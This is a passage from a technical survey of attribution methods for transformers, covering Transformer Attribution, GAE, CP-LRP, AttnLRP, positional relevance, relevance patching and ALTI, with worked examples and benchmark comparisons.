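Like attention rollout, Transformer Attribution builds one matrix per layer and multiplies the matrices together, but its matrices depend on the target class. To compute them, Chefer and colleagues work backward from that class twice, once to propagate relevance with rules adapted from LRP and once to compute ordinary gradients. They multiply the relevance by the gradient at each attention weight and set negative products to zero before combining the layers.

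### The algorithm

1. The target class gets a relevance of 1 and every other class gets 0.

2. In a linear layer, input j receives

   R_j = Σ_i (x_j · w_ji / Σ_j′ x_j′ · w_j′i) · R_i

   where both sums include only pairs of input and weight whose product is not negative. This is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. It also works with GELU's negative outputs, because a negative input with a negative weight counts as support.

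3. Where the model adds or multiplies two computed quantities, as in residual connections and attention, each gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. The rescaling from the previous section then keeps the total at 1.

4. In each layer, every attention weight now has a relevance, R, and a gradient, ∇A, the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight. The layer's matrix is

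   Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

   where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero.

5. The product Ā_L · … · Ā_2 · Ā_1 combines the layers, and the class token's row gives the scores. For an image, the patch scores go back into their grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, as in rollout. The relevance R reflects everything between the attention weight and the output, including the value vectors and feed-forward layers that rollout leaves out. The gradient shows whether a larger attention weight would raise or lower the target class's score, so it can separate heads that support that class from heads that oppose it.

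Both R and ∇A are computed backward from the chosen class, unlike rollout's attention weights, so the map can change with the class. The gradient probably causes most of that change, since Chefer and colleagues found that the LRP variants they tested gave nearly the same map whichever class they explained.

### One layer with a positive and a negative head

Suppose the class token in the film review has a vector with two entries, initially (0.2, 0). Head 1 adds its output to the first entry and head 2 adds its output to the second. The "positive" logit is the first entry minus the second, and the "negative" logit is the second minus the first. We leave out the word "and", which contributes nothing.

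| Head | Word | Attention | Value | Gradient | Relevance | Gradient × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "good" | 0.6 | 2 | +2 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| 1 | "awful" | 0.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | "good" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "awful" | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The heads output 0.8 and 0.5, so the vector becomes (1.0, 0.5) and the "positive" logit is 0.5. Multiplying attention by gradient gives the true signed contributions, which are +1.2 for "good" and −0.9 (−0.4 − 0.5) for "awful".

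The relevance column follows from the rules. The second entry lowers the logit, so it gets no relevance, and neither does head 2. The first entry gets all the relevance, with 0.2 going to the class token's copied vector and 0.8 to head 1. Head 1's relevance is split equally between the attention weights and the values. The 0.4 for the weights consists of +0.6 for "good" and −0.2 for "awful".

Averaging the last column over the two heads gives the Transformer Attribution scores. The table compares them with rollout, written as I plus the average attention, and with Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), which uses attention in place of relevance.

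| Method and target | "good" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout, either class | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Transformer Attribution, "positive" | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Transformer Attribution, "negative" | 0 | 0.25 |
| GAE, "positive" | 0.60 | 0 |
| GAE, "negative" | 0 | 0.45 |

Transformer Attribution highlights "good" for one class and "awful" for the other, which rollout can't do. But it also gives "awful" a small positive score for the "positive" class, although the word opposed that class in both heads. This happens because the word's relevance and gradient in head 1 are both negative, so their product is positive.

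### The ablation study

Chefer and colleagues tested three reduced versions on ViT-Base. They measured how well the maps matched the outlines of labelled objects (mIoU, the overlap between the two areas divided by their combined area). They also removed pixels in order of relevance and recorded the average accuracy, which should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly when they are removed last.

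| Version | mIoU | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention in place of its gradient | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Only the layer nearest the output | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Only a layer near the input | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

Using the last layer alone comes within about two points of the full method on all three measures, so multiplying the matrices through the network adds little. Chefer and colleagues attribute the method's advantage mostly to combining relevance with gradients. But gradients also add only a little, since relevance alone at the last layer, under the older LRP rules, reached an mIoU of 57.94.

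The study gives little evidence about class-specificity, because the removal tests used only explanations of the class the model had predicted. In a separate test of the full method, explaining the correct class instead improved the two removal scores to 16.04 and 55.04. The gain can come only from images the model got wrong, because for all other images the two classes are the same.

The last layer may not dominate in larger models. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) averages the positive attention gradients over layers without multiplying the layers together. In tests that removed the least relevant pixels first, the method did best on ViT-B/16 with only a few layers, but improved on the larger ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 as it included more. Which layer has the strongest signal also depends on training. Among three ViT-L/14 models with the same architecture, it was the last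 layer in two and the second-to-last in the third. But LeGrad computes a separate class score from each layer's tokens, so its results don't apply directly to Transformer Attribution.

### GAE: the same method without LRP

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself:

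Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

GAE starts with R = I and updates it at each layer by R ← R + Ā · R. This is the same as multiplying R by I + Ā, so nothing else changes for a model with only self-attention.

GAE is much easier to implement than LRP because it only requires recording the attention weights and their gradients, while LRP requires its own version of every layer in the network. GAE is also faster than propagating relevance to the input. On ViT-B/16, Bousselham and colleagues measured 21 images per second for GAE and 4 for LRP.

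Dropping LRP caused almost no loss of accuracy. On ViT-Base, GAE scored 17.32 when the most relevant pixels were removed first (lower is better) and 54.61 when the least relevant were removed first (higher is better), against 17.03 and 54.16 for Transformer Attribution. GAE had a clearer advantage on VisualBERT, which answers questions about images using only self-attention. When words were removed, it scored 31.66 against 33.91 with the most relevant first and 52.79 against 49.68 with the least relevant first. Chefer and colleagues also put LRP back into GAE for another model, LXMERT, but saw no improvement in any of four tests, and they recommend leaving it out.

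In these tests, the whole relevance pass turned out to be dispensable, including the rescaling at residual connections.

GAE also avoids the false support for "awful" in the example. Multiplying attention by its gradient is gradient × input applied to the attention weights, so before clipping it gives exactly the contributions through each head, with the other attention weights held fixed. In a deep network each product is only a local approximation, but it still has a clear meaning.

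It does bring back a weakness of raw attention. Bousselham and colleagues found that GAE's image maps often highlight background patches that receive a lot of attention. Multiplying by the gradient reduces such a patch's score only if its gradient is small.

### Cross-attention between text and images

LXMERT processes the question and the image in separate streams. In its cross-attention layers, words attend to image regions and vice versa. These attention matrices need not be square, so rollout can't simply include them in its matrix product.

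GAE instead keeps four running matrices. R_tt and R_ii trace influence within the text and within the image, and start as identity matrices. R_ti and R_it trace the influence of the image on the text and of the text on the image, and start at zero. When words attend to other words, the updates are

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā · R_tt

R_ti ← R_ti + Ā · R_ti

The second line is there because a word may already carry information from the image, which it passes on to other words. When words attend to image regions, the updates are

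R_ti ← R_ti + R̄_ttᵀ · Ā · R̄_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā · R_it

The rules for the image stream are the same with t and i exchanged. At the end, the class token's row in R_tt gives the scores for the words, and its row in R_ti gives the scores for the image regions.

The bars mean that GAE subtracts the identity matrix, scales each row of the remainder to sum to one, and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues do this because multiplying by gradients makes the entries small, and they want a token's own content and its context to count equally. Rollout also weights the two equally, which gives context too much weight in the models that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

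The equal weighting nevertheless helped on DETR, an object detector whose decoder uses cross-attention to read the encoded image. Chefer and colleagues took the row of image scores for each detected object and turned it into an outline of that object. They did this for 5,000 photographs and measured average precision, counting an overlap of 20% as a match instead of the usual 50%. GAE scored 13.1 with the equal weighting and 11.7 without it. Transformer Attribution scored 7.2, but it has no rule for cross-attention, so they used only the last cross-attention layer, and the gap therefore shows the value of GAE's cross-attention rules rather than of dropping LRP.

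Keeping the earlier matrix in each update was essential. Replacing R + Ā · R with Ā · R reduced average precision to 0.1. With the same change on LXMERT, removing the highest-scoring image regions first had almost the same effect as removing the lowest-scoring ones first (60.40 and 60.41), so the ranking no longer distinguished important regions from unimportant ones.

### What the scores add up to

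Sarpong and Commey write that relevance propagation for transformers satisfies conservation at each layer. In Transformer Attribution, the relevance satisfies conservation but the final map does not. In the two-head example, the relevance at the layer's input sums to 1, with 0.2 for the copied vector, 0.4 for the attention weights and 0.4 for the values. The class token's row of Ā is 1, 0.6 and 0.1, which sums to 1.7, while the logit is 0.5. Multiplying by the gradient breaks conservation even before any clipping, and the conserved total of 1 would not have equaled the logit either.

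The scores also depend on the scale of the logits. If M is the part of each layer's matrix added to the identity, two layers give

(I + M₂) · (I + M₁) = I + M₁ + M₂ + M₂ · M₁

Multiplying every logit by 10 does not change the predicted class, but it can change how the tokens rank. Every gradient becomes 10 times larger, so M₁ and M₂ grow by a factor of 10 and M₂ · M₁ by a factor of 100. A token that scores 0.02 through one layer ranks above a token that scores 0.01 through both, but after the change their scores are 0.2 and 1.0. GAE has the same problem in models with only self-attention. When the entries of M are small, the product is close to the sum of the layers, which may be why multiplying the layers changed so little in the ablation.

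Achtibat and colleagues object that multiplying relevance by the gradient approximates the average squared relevance, which is not what additive methods such as LRP mean by relevance. The reason is easy to see if relevance is gradient × input:

∇A · R = ∇A · (A · ∇A) = A · (∇A)² = R² / A

This can't be negative, so clipping would remove nothing and opposing tokens would count as support, as "awful" did in head 1.

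The formula is only approximate for Transformer Attribution, whose rules drop opposing terms and rescale the rest, so relevance and gradient can differ in sign. In the original three-word review with one head, the rescaling reverses the signs of both words' relevance. The product of relevance and gradient is then negative for both words, and the method assigns zero to both "good" and "awful". The squaring objection doesn't apply to GAE, which multiplies by the gradient only once.

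Achtibat and colleagues also point out that both methods score only attention weights. The feed-forward layers affect these scores through the backward passes, but a user can't learn from the scores which neuron in those layers mattered.

### The deleted negative evidence

Chefer and colleagues criticised rollout for mixing positive and negative contributions that should have cancelled. Their method separates the two but then discards the negative ones, so its map cannot show which tokens count against the target class. A user can compute the map for a competing class instead, but evidence for the class "negative" is not always evidence against the class "positive", because a word can raise or lower both logits.

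In their defence, they never promised an additive account of the logit. They wrote that it is unclear whether a map should cover the whole object or only the parts that decide the label. They said they wanted to avoid such disputes and improve results on accepted benchmarks. A positive map is often enough to find an object of a given class. Both methods also did best on transformers in the faithfulness violation test.

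Removing the clipping is not enough to restore the negative scores. Each layer's gradient is already that of the final logit, so multiplying across layers can count the same sign twice. Suppose attention from "film" to "awful" has a score of −0.4 in one layer, and attention from the class token to "film" has a score of −0.5 in the next. Their product is +0.2, although both steps lowered the logit.

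Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, avoid this by averaging the layers. They explain CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, and look for words with negative attributions. When one object's name in a caption had been swapped for a similar one, the word with the lowest attribution was the swapped word 71.6% of the time. Deleting each word in turn and picking the one whose removal raised CLIP's score most found the swapped word 56.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69.8% when they kept only the negative attributions before averaging over heads, so the positive ones helped identify the negative words. The test measures whether the method finds known errors, which is not quite the same as faithfulness to the model.

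Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, remove the clipping from GAE but still multiply the layers. In photographs with two kinds of animal, the target animal came out positive and the other negative. With only one animal, the maps were poor and often covered only part of it. Cui and colleagues suggest that all the classes then rely on the same region, so no separate region provides evidence against the target class. When they used absolute gradients instead, the maps covered the animal but were similar for different classes.

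The signed version was compared with GAE on 5,000 images, each joined to a picture of a zebra. The two did about equally well when the highest-scoring patches were removed first. The signed version did better when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first, because it removed the zebra early, which made the class of the original image easier to recognise. The comparison favours signed scores, since every image contains an obvious competing class.

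A signed map can also compare two classes for the same object. For a photograph of a bald eagle labelled "kite", Cui and colleagues explained the difference between the two classes' logits and found that the white head counted towards "kite". They then checked the training images labelled "kite" and found many bald eagles among them.

Clipping remains common even in methods that return to LRP. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Chefer and Wolf, builds on the rules of Achtibat and colleagues and adds relevance for token positions. The method propagates signed relevance to the input, then sums only the positive entries of each token's vector. A token with entries of +0.3 and −1.5 would score +0.3, so a word that mostly counts against the target can still appear to support it.

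## Relevance rules for attention, softmax and layer normalisation

Relevance can be propagated from the target score back to the input tokens without clipping or rollout if every operation in between has a suitable rule. Linear layers have such rules, and GELU can pass relevance through unchanged. Suitable rules are harder to find for layer normalisation, the softmax and the products in attention. Ali and colleagues proposed rules for these in 2022, in a method that later papers call CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation". Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP in 2024. The two methods treat layer normalisation the same way but use different rules for attention.

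### Layer normalisation

Without its learned factors, layer normalisation computes

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(ε + Var(x))

where ε is the small constant that an earlier section left out when it found that gradient × input passes back a total of zero. To include it, multiply every input by a number t and see how fast the output grows at t = 1. The numerator grows in proportion to t, but the variance grows with t², so

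dy_i/dt = y_i · (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x)))

The sum of x_i · ∂f/∂x_i is the derivative of the target score f with respect to t. The chain rule then gives the equation that Ali and colleagues proved:

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))) · Σ_i R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

The individual scores are nonzero, but they cancel. For the input (3, 2, 1), with the first output (1.22) as the target, gradient × input gives +0.61, −0.82 and +0.20, which sum to zero before rounding.

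Holding the denominator constant fixes this. The layer then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, so it is linear and the 0-rule applies. The scores become +2.45, −0.82 and −0.41, which sum to 1.22.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition, with zero as the root point. The derivation adds little support because it assigns both the linear term and the bias term to the only input, which would then receive all the relevance whatever the slope. The slope at zero is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, so for a variance of 1 the linear term is 1,000 times too large, and the bias term cancels the excess.

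### The product of attention weights and values

An attention head multiplies weights by values, and gradient × input doubles the relevance of such products because it assigns the full product to each factor. In the three-word review, the weights and the values would each get +1.0 for "good" and −1.2 for "awful", for a total of −0.4 instead of attention's −0.2.

AttnLRP halves both. With o_ip for entry p of the head's output at position i, the weight a_ij gets

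R(a_ij) = Σ_p a_ij · v_jp / (2 · o_ip + ε) · R(o_ip)

and the value entry v_jp gets the same terms summed over i. "Good" now has +0.5 on its weight and +0.5 on its value, and "awful" has −0.6 on each. Achtibat and colleagues justify the even split with Shapley values. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both deserve the same credit, and with N factors each would get 1/N.

CP-LRP instead holds the attention weights constant and assigns all the relevance to the values. The choice matters more in deep models because, under AttnLRP, a path through the values of several attention layers loses half of its relevance at each layer, while a path through the residual connections loses none.

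The even split also depends on how the software groups the factors of a product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes 2 × 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 3 × 4 first. The rule for three factors would give each 8.

Another experiment used two small networks that classify handwritten digits using attention without a softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, so two correct implementations of a model can get different explanations. The experiment doesn't measure an error in standard transformers, where the softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order.

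### Four ways through the softmax

The softmax turns matches, the scaled dot products of queries and keys, into attention weights. In the review, matches of 0 for "good", −1.61 for "and" and −0.22 for "awful" produce weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. AttnLRP has assigned these weights relevances of +0.5, 0 and −0.6, which it next propagates to the matches.

The simplest option is the identity rule, which hands each match the relevance of its weight. A second option approximates the softmax by a straight line at the actual input. The line has a constant term, or bias, and the rule spreads the bias's relevance equally over the matches. AttnLRP uses the same line but lets the bias keep its share:

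R(m_j) = m_j · (R(a_j) − a_j · Σ_k R(a_k))

where m_j is the match and a_j its weight. CP-LRP needs no rule here, since it sends no relevance to the weights in the first place.

| Word | Match | Relevance of the weight | Identity rule | Bias spread equally | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.07 | 0 |
| "and" | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| "awful" | −0.22 | −0.60 | −0.60 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
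| Kept by the bias | | | none | none | −0.21 |

All three columns sum to −0.1 before rounding. AttnLRP gives the match of "awful" a positive score because the match is slightly negative. A match of zero would have drawn more attention to the word and lowered the logit.

Achtibat and colleagues defend letting the bias term absorb some of the relevance on the grounds that the softmax gives nonzero outputs even when its inputs are zero. If all N attention scores are zero, every weight is still 1/N, so part of the output doesn't come from the input.

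Their other reason is numerical. The identity rule and the spread bias give relevance to the match for "good", although that match is 0, and the next rule divides by the match. If the match is the sum of 2 and −2 and the stabilising constant is 10⁻⁶, a relevance of 0.5 becomes +1,000,000 and −1,000,000. AttnLRP avoids this because it multiplies by the match, so a match of zero gets no relevance.

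Achtibat and colleagues compared all four options on LLaMA 2-7B with a single prompt, a question about the height climbers reached on Mount Everest in 1922. Relevances stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP. With the identity rule and the spread bias, they ranged from −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. The cause is not specific to this prompt, since any softmax can turn an input near zero into a sizeable weight. Three layers that each multiply the relevances by 100,000 are enough to reach 10¹⁵.

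The absorbing bias can block relevance when the softmax is nearly certain. If one weight is close to 1 and holds all the relevance R, the formula gives its match a relevance of about m_j · (R − R) = 0. Inside attention, the values still carry their half of the relevance, but at a classifier's final softmax none would get through. Achtibat and colleagues therefore start the propagation from the logit.

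### CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the same example

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | scale held constant | scale held constant |
| Weights × values | all to the values | half to each |
| Softmax | nothing passes | straight-line approximation, bias keeps its share |
| Queries × keys | nothing passes | half to each |

For the whole review, with the class token supplying the query and the words supplying keys and values, the methods give these scores:

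| Method | "good" | "and" | "awful" | class token | bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +1.00 | −0.03 | −0.95 | +0.72 | none | 0.74 |
| CP-LRP | +1.00 | 0 | −1.20 | +0.50 | none | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | +0.50 | −0.01 | −0.54 | +0.55 | −0.21 | 0.30 |

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, as the first section did, and it gives the same signed contributions. AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the class token through its query, and the relevance scores add up to the logit of 0.3 only when the bias is included.

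Gradient × input overshoots because an attention head adds twice the covariance between the matches and the vectors it averages, multiplied by the gradient. Ali and colleagues proved this for centred inputs. Here the covariance is 0.22, which accounts for the extra 0.44. Matches and vectors come from the same tokens, so in a trained model they will usually be correlated.

CP-LRP is easy to implement in PyTorch. The user applies detach(), which keeps a tensor's value but stops gradients from flowing through it, to the attention weights and the layer normalisation denominator, then runs ordinary gradient × input. This takes no longer than gradient × input without detach() and is usually slightly faster. AttnLRP also needs only one backward pass, but it requires its own backward rules for the softmax and the products.

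To check conservation, Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the model's output on film reviews and handwritten digits. CP-LRP's sums followed the output closely, and the small deviations probably come from biases in the linear layers. On digits, the sums from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They also tested the two rules separately on sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset). In one test, they started from a sentence of placeholders, restored the words from most to least relevant, and averaged the probability of the correct class. In the other, they removed words from least to most relevant and measured the squared change in the logits.

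| Rules | Restoring words (higher is better) | Removing words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.908 | 1.56 |

Most of the improvement comes from the layer normalisation rule, as expected, because layer normalisation otherwise loses almost all the relevance. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone lowered the first measure from 0.920 to 0.911, while both rules together raised it to 0.939.

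### Why vision transformers also need the γ-rule

In vision transformers, these rules still leave the gradient noise described earlier. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that it affects language models less because words are discrete.

Their remedy is the γ-rule, which dampens opposing contributions. They apply it with γ = 0.25 to the layer that turns patches into vectors and with γ = 0.05 to the linear layers outside attention. They keep the ε-rule for the linear layers inside attention.

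On ViT-B-16, a mid-sized vision transformer, the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Pixels were removed from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and each method was scored by the area between the two curves of the model's logit, where a larger area is better. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, while AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the γ-rule.

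Achtibat and colleagues found the settings by trying many combinations in this same kind of test, which favours the tuned versions over methods with nothing to tune. Two larger vision transformers ended up with the same settings, but the researchers say other models may not.

### The dispute over the softmax

Queries and keys determine the attention weights, but CP-LRP gives them no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this makes the scores less faithful and leaves part of the model unexplained. To test this, they started with CP-LRP in every layer and replaced its rules with AttnLRP's, one type of layer at a time. For LLaMA 2-7B, they measured the area between the two removal curves. For Mixtral 8x7b, they counted how often the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

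| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and feed-forward gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also the choice of experts | not applicable | not applicable | 0.96 |

The last two rows concern parts that Ali and colleagues did not discuss. In LLaMA 2, a feed-forward layer multiplies one branch by a gate computed from another. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose which of several feed-forward networks, called experts, process each token. For CP-LRP, Achtibat and colleagues held the gates constant by analogy with the attention weights. About half of AttnLRP's advantage in both models comes from these parts, so the overall scores overstate the benefit of propagating relevance through attention. In vision transformers, AttnLRP's advantage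 is small enough that Achtibat and colleagues recommend not propagating relevance through the softmax when speed matters.

You et al. reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They hid one token at a time from BERT and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, which they call the leave-one-out effect. For each text, they computed the correlation between these effects and the attribution scores, then averaged the correlations across texts. On sentences from film reviews (SST), the average was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which has longer texts, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

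To find out where the difference arises, they used CP-LRP's treatment of attention in some of BERT's twelve layers and AttnLRP's in the rest.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that most of the harm from the softmax rule occurs in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this clearly. Using constant weights in layer 10 alone raises the correlation to 0.32, and using them in only the last six layers works slightly better than using them in all twelve. On IMDB the pattern is weaker and partly reversed, because constant weights in the last two layers make the agreement worse.

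They offer two explanations for the softmax error. The first is that when all matches are close to zero, LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that had no effect. This describes the spread-bias rule better than AttnLRP, which multiplies by the match and so gives such tokens almost no relevance. The second, which is more convincing, is that a linear approximation of softmax is inaccurate when matches are large and similar. For example, if two tokens both have a match of 10, each gets a weight of 0.5, and setting one match to zero lowers its weight by almost 0.5. The linear approximation predicts a drop of 2.5, which is impossible.

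Besides blocking the softmax, the experiment gives the values all the relevance instead of half, because it treats the attention weights as constant. The words therefore gain weight relative to what passes through the residual connections. You et al. did not test a version that blocks the softmax but still gives the values only half the relevance, which would separate the two effects.

The two sides also measure different things. You et al. ran a removal test like that of Achtibat et al. and included leave-one-out effects as one of the methods tested.

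| Scores used to rank tokens | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |

Leave-one-out did worst of the three on both datasets, although the correlation test uses it as the reference. It measures the effect of removing one word while all the others remain, and in a long review the others often convey the same information. A method can therefore agree poorly with leave-one-out and still rank words well for removing many of them.

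For short texts and a BERT-like model, CP-LRP better predicts the effect of deleting one word. AttnLRP has better evidence in language models with gated layers or experts, and unlike CP-LRP, it can score queries and keys. It is still unclear whether relevance should pass through the softmax, because both sets of experiments changed other rules at the same time.

### Relevance that belongs to positions

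Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Bakish and colleagues argued in 2025 that LRP methods had been losing the relevance of this information. In older models, the vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token embedding E and a position vector P. They divide its relevance with the ε-rule:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(P + E)

and add the position's share to the token's score. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, positions held 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance.

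The position's share of the relevance is lost only if a method continues past the sum P + E to E and discards the rest. Ali and colleagues stopped at P + E in their conservation check, so their token scores already included that share.

Most current language models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an input to every attention layer and give it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. In models that subtract a distance penalty from the query-key match score, they divide the relevance of the distance i − j between the two positions. This can bring back the earlier instability. For example, positions 1,000 and 998 are only 2 apart, so they would get 500 and −499 times the relevance of their distance.

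Bakish and colleagues support the idea with a toy model whose output depends only on position. Existing rules give all of its tokens a score of zero, which they call unfaithful. But replacing a token in this model would not change the output, so zero is the right score unless the question is which positions mattered, rather than which words.

On LLaMA 2-7B, they restored the words of IMDB reviews in order of relevance, as in the test of CP-LRP.

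| Method | Result (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 |
| Both combined | 0.796 |
| Both, without separate positive sums for each layer | 0.759 |

The full method keeps a separate positional score for each layer and adds up only the positive ones. Without this step, it does worse than AttnLRP (last row), which is a problem for the paper's explanation. The gain may come from how the scores are combined and not from the positional relevance itself.

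Positional relevance alone does almost as well as AttnLRP, which is also surprising. The rule for rotary encoding may explain this. A rotated query still contains the content of its word, so a score based on the query's relevance reflects the word's meaning as well as its position.

The combined maps were better in most tests on DeiT, but on the smallest version AttnLRP was better at finding the patches whose removal hurts performance most.

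### The same rules for neurons and layers

LRP's backward pass computes a relevance for every neuron, so it can also be used to explain a model's internal parts. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to Phi-1.5, a small language model, to find the neurons most relevant to its predicting "Arctic" in a sentence about where ice bears live. They switched off one of these neurons, which responded to texts about cold, and strongly amplified another neuron that responded to sweets. The model then wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the neurons influence the output in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence that AttnLRP ranked the neurons correctly, because strongly amplifying a less relevant neuron might also change the text.

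A stricter check compares the scores with the effects of intervening on each component. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient, but the estimates are often poor in deep models.

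Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, short for relevance patching, replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient:

effect of n ≈ (n in the second prompt − n in the first prompt) · ρ

where ρ is the factor by which LRP multiplies the component's activation to get its relevance. The rules are those of CP-LRP for attention and layer normalisation, and the same as LibraGrad's for GELU and gated branches. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

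The test of RelP used 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, with the two names swapped in the second sentence. The target was the difference between the two names' logits. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with real activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. It also did better across the other models tested, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families.

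The improvement was large for feed-forward layers and the residual stream but smaller for attention outputs. Layer normalisation is one likely reason, since earlier work blamed it when attribution patching failed in the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention might close the remaining gap. They used short sentences with a one-word answer and a known counterpart, so the figures may not hold for longer generated text.

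*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) makes the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP adjustable. It sends the target backward through the value, query and key paths of each attention head, using three weights that sum to one, and takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 correspond to CP-LRP's treatment of attention, and weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ to AttnLRP's. The method outperformed attention rollout and integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B, but the comparison on input tokens included neither LRP method, so it doesn't show which weights are best.

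In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) question whether hand-written rules are the right approach for internal components. They describe AttnLRP and RelP as gradient × input with manual changes to the backward pass, and instead learn the ranking of components directly. At each training step, their method draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and replaces the activations of the others with those from a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer.

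On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of such tasks, the learned rankings beat every other method tested, including AttnLRP. The training objective is close to what the benchmark measures, which gives the method an advantage over AttnLRP. The method also learns one ranking for a whole task from many pairs of prompts, while LRP can explain a single prompt with one backward pass and no training.

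## Signed attribution by decomposing representations or comparing two runs

Much of the disagreement about LRP in transformers is about how to propagate relevance backward through a product or a softmax. One alternative splits each token's vector, during the forward pass, into the parts that came from each input token. Another runs the model on the original input and on a masked one, then divides the measured difference in the output among the masked tokens.

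### Splitting the output of an attention block

Vector decomposition builds on the analysis with which Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of BERT's attention output comes from other tokens. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the output of an attention block at position i as

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + bias terms

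where T_i(x_j) is the part that came from position j:

T_i(x_j) = L · (Σ_h a_ij,h · W_O,h · W_V,h · x_j) / σ

For each head h, the formula multiplies the attention weight by the value and output matrices. If j = i, it also adds the vector copied by the residual connection to the sum inside the brackets. The matrix L and the standard deviation σ represent layer normalisation. With the attention weights and σ fixed at the values the model computed, the parts and bias terms add up exactly to the block's output.

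Each part is still a vector, so it can point in the same direction as the output or against it, and can raise or lower a given logit. Whether a method keeps the sign depends on how it then processes these vectors.

### How ALTI and Information Flow Routes lose the sign

Kobayashi and colleagues reduced each part to its length. Ferrando and colleagues object that length ignores direction, which carries information because the output vectors of BERT-like models all point in nearly the same direction while the parts point in many directions. They also object that the ordinary length squares every entry, so a few very large entries dominate it.

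Their method, ALTI, scores each part by how close it is to the whole:

c_ij ∝ max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖)

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The scores for each position sum to one. ALTI then multiplies these score matrices across layers, as attention rollout does with attention weights.

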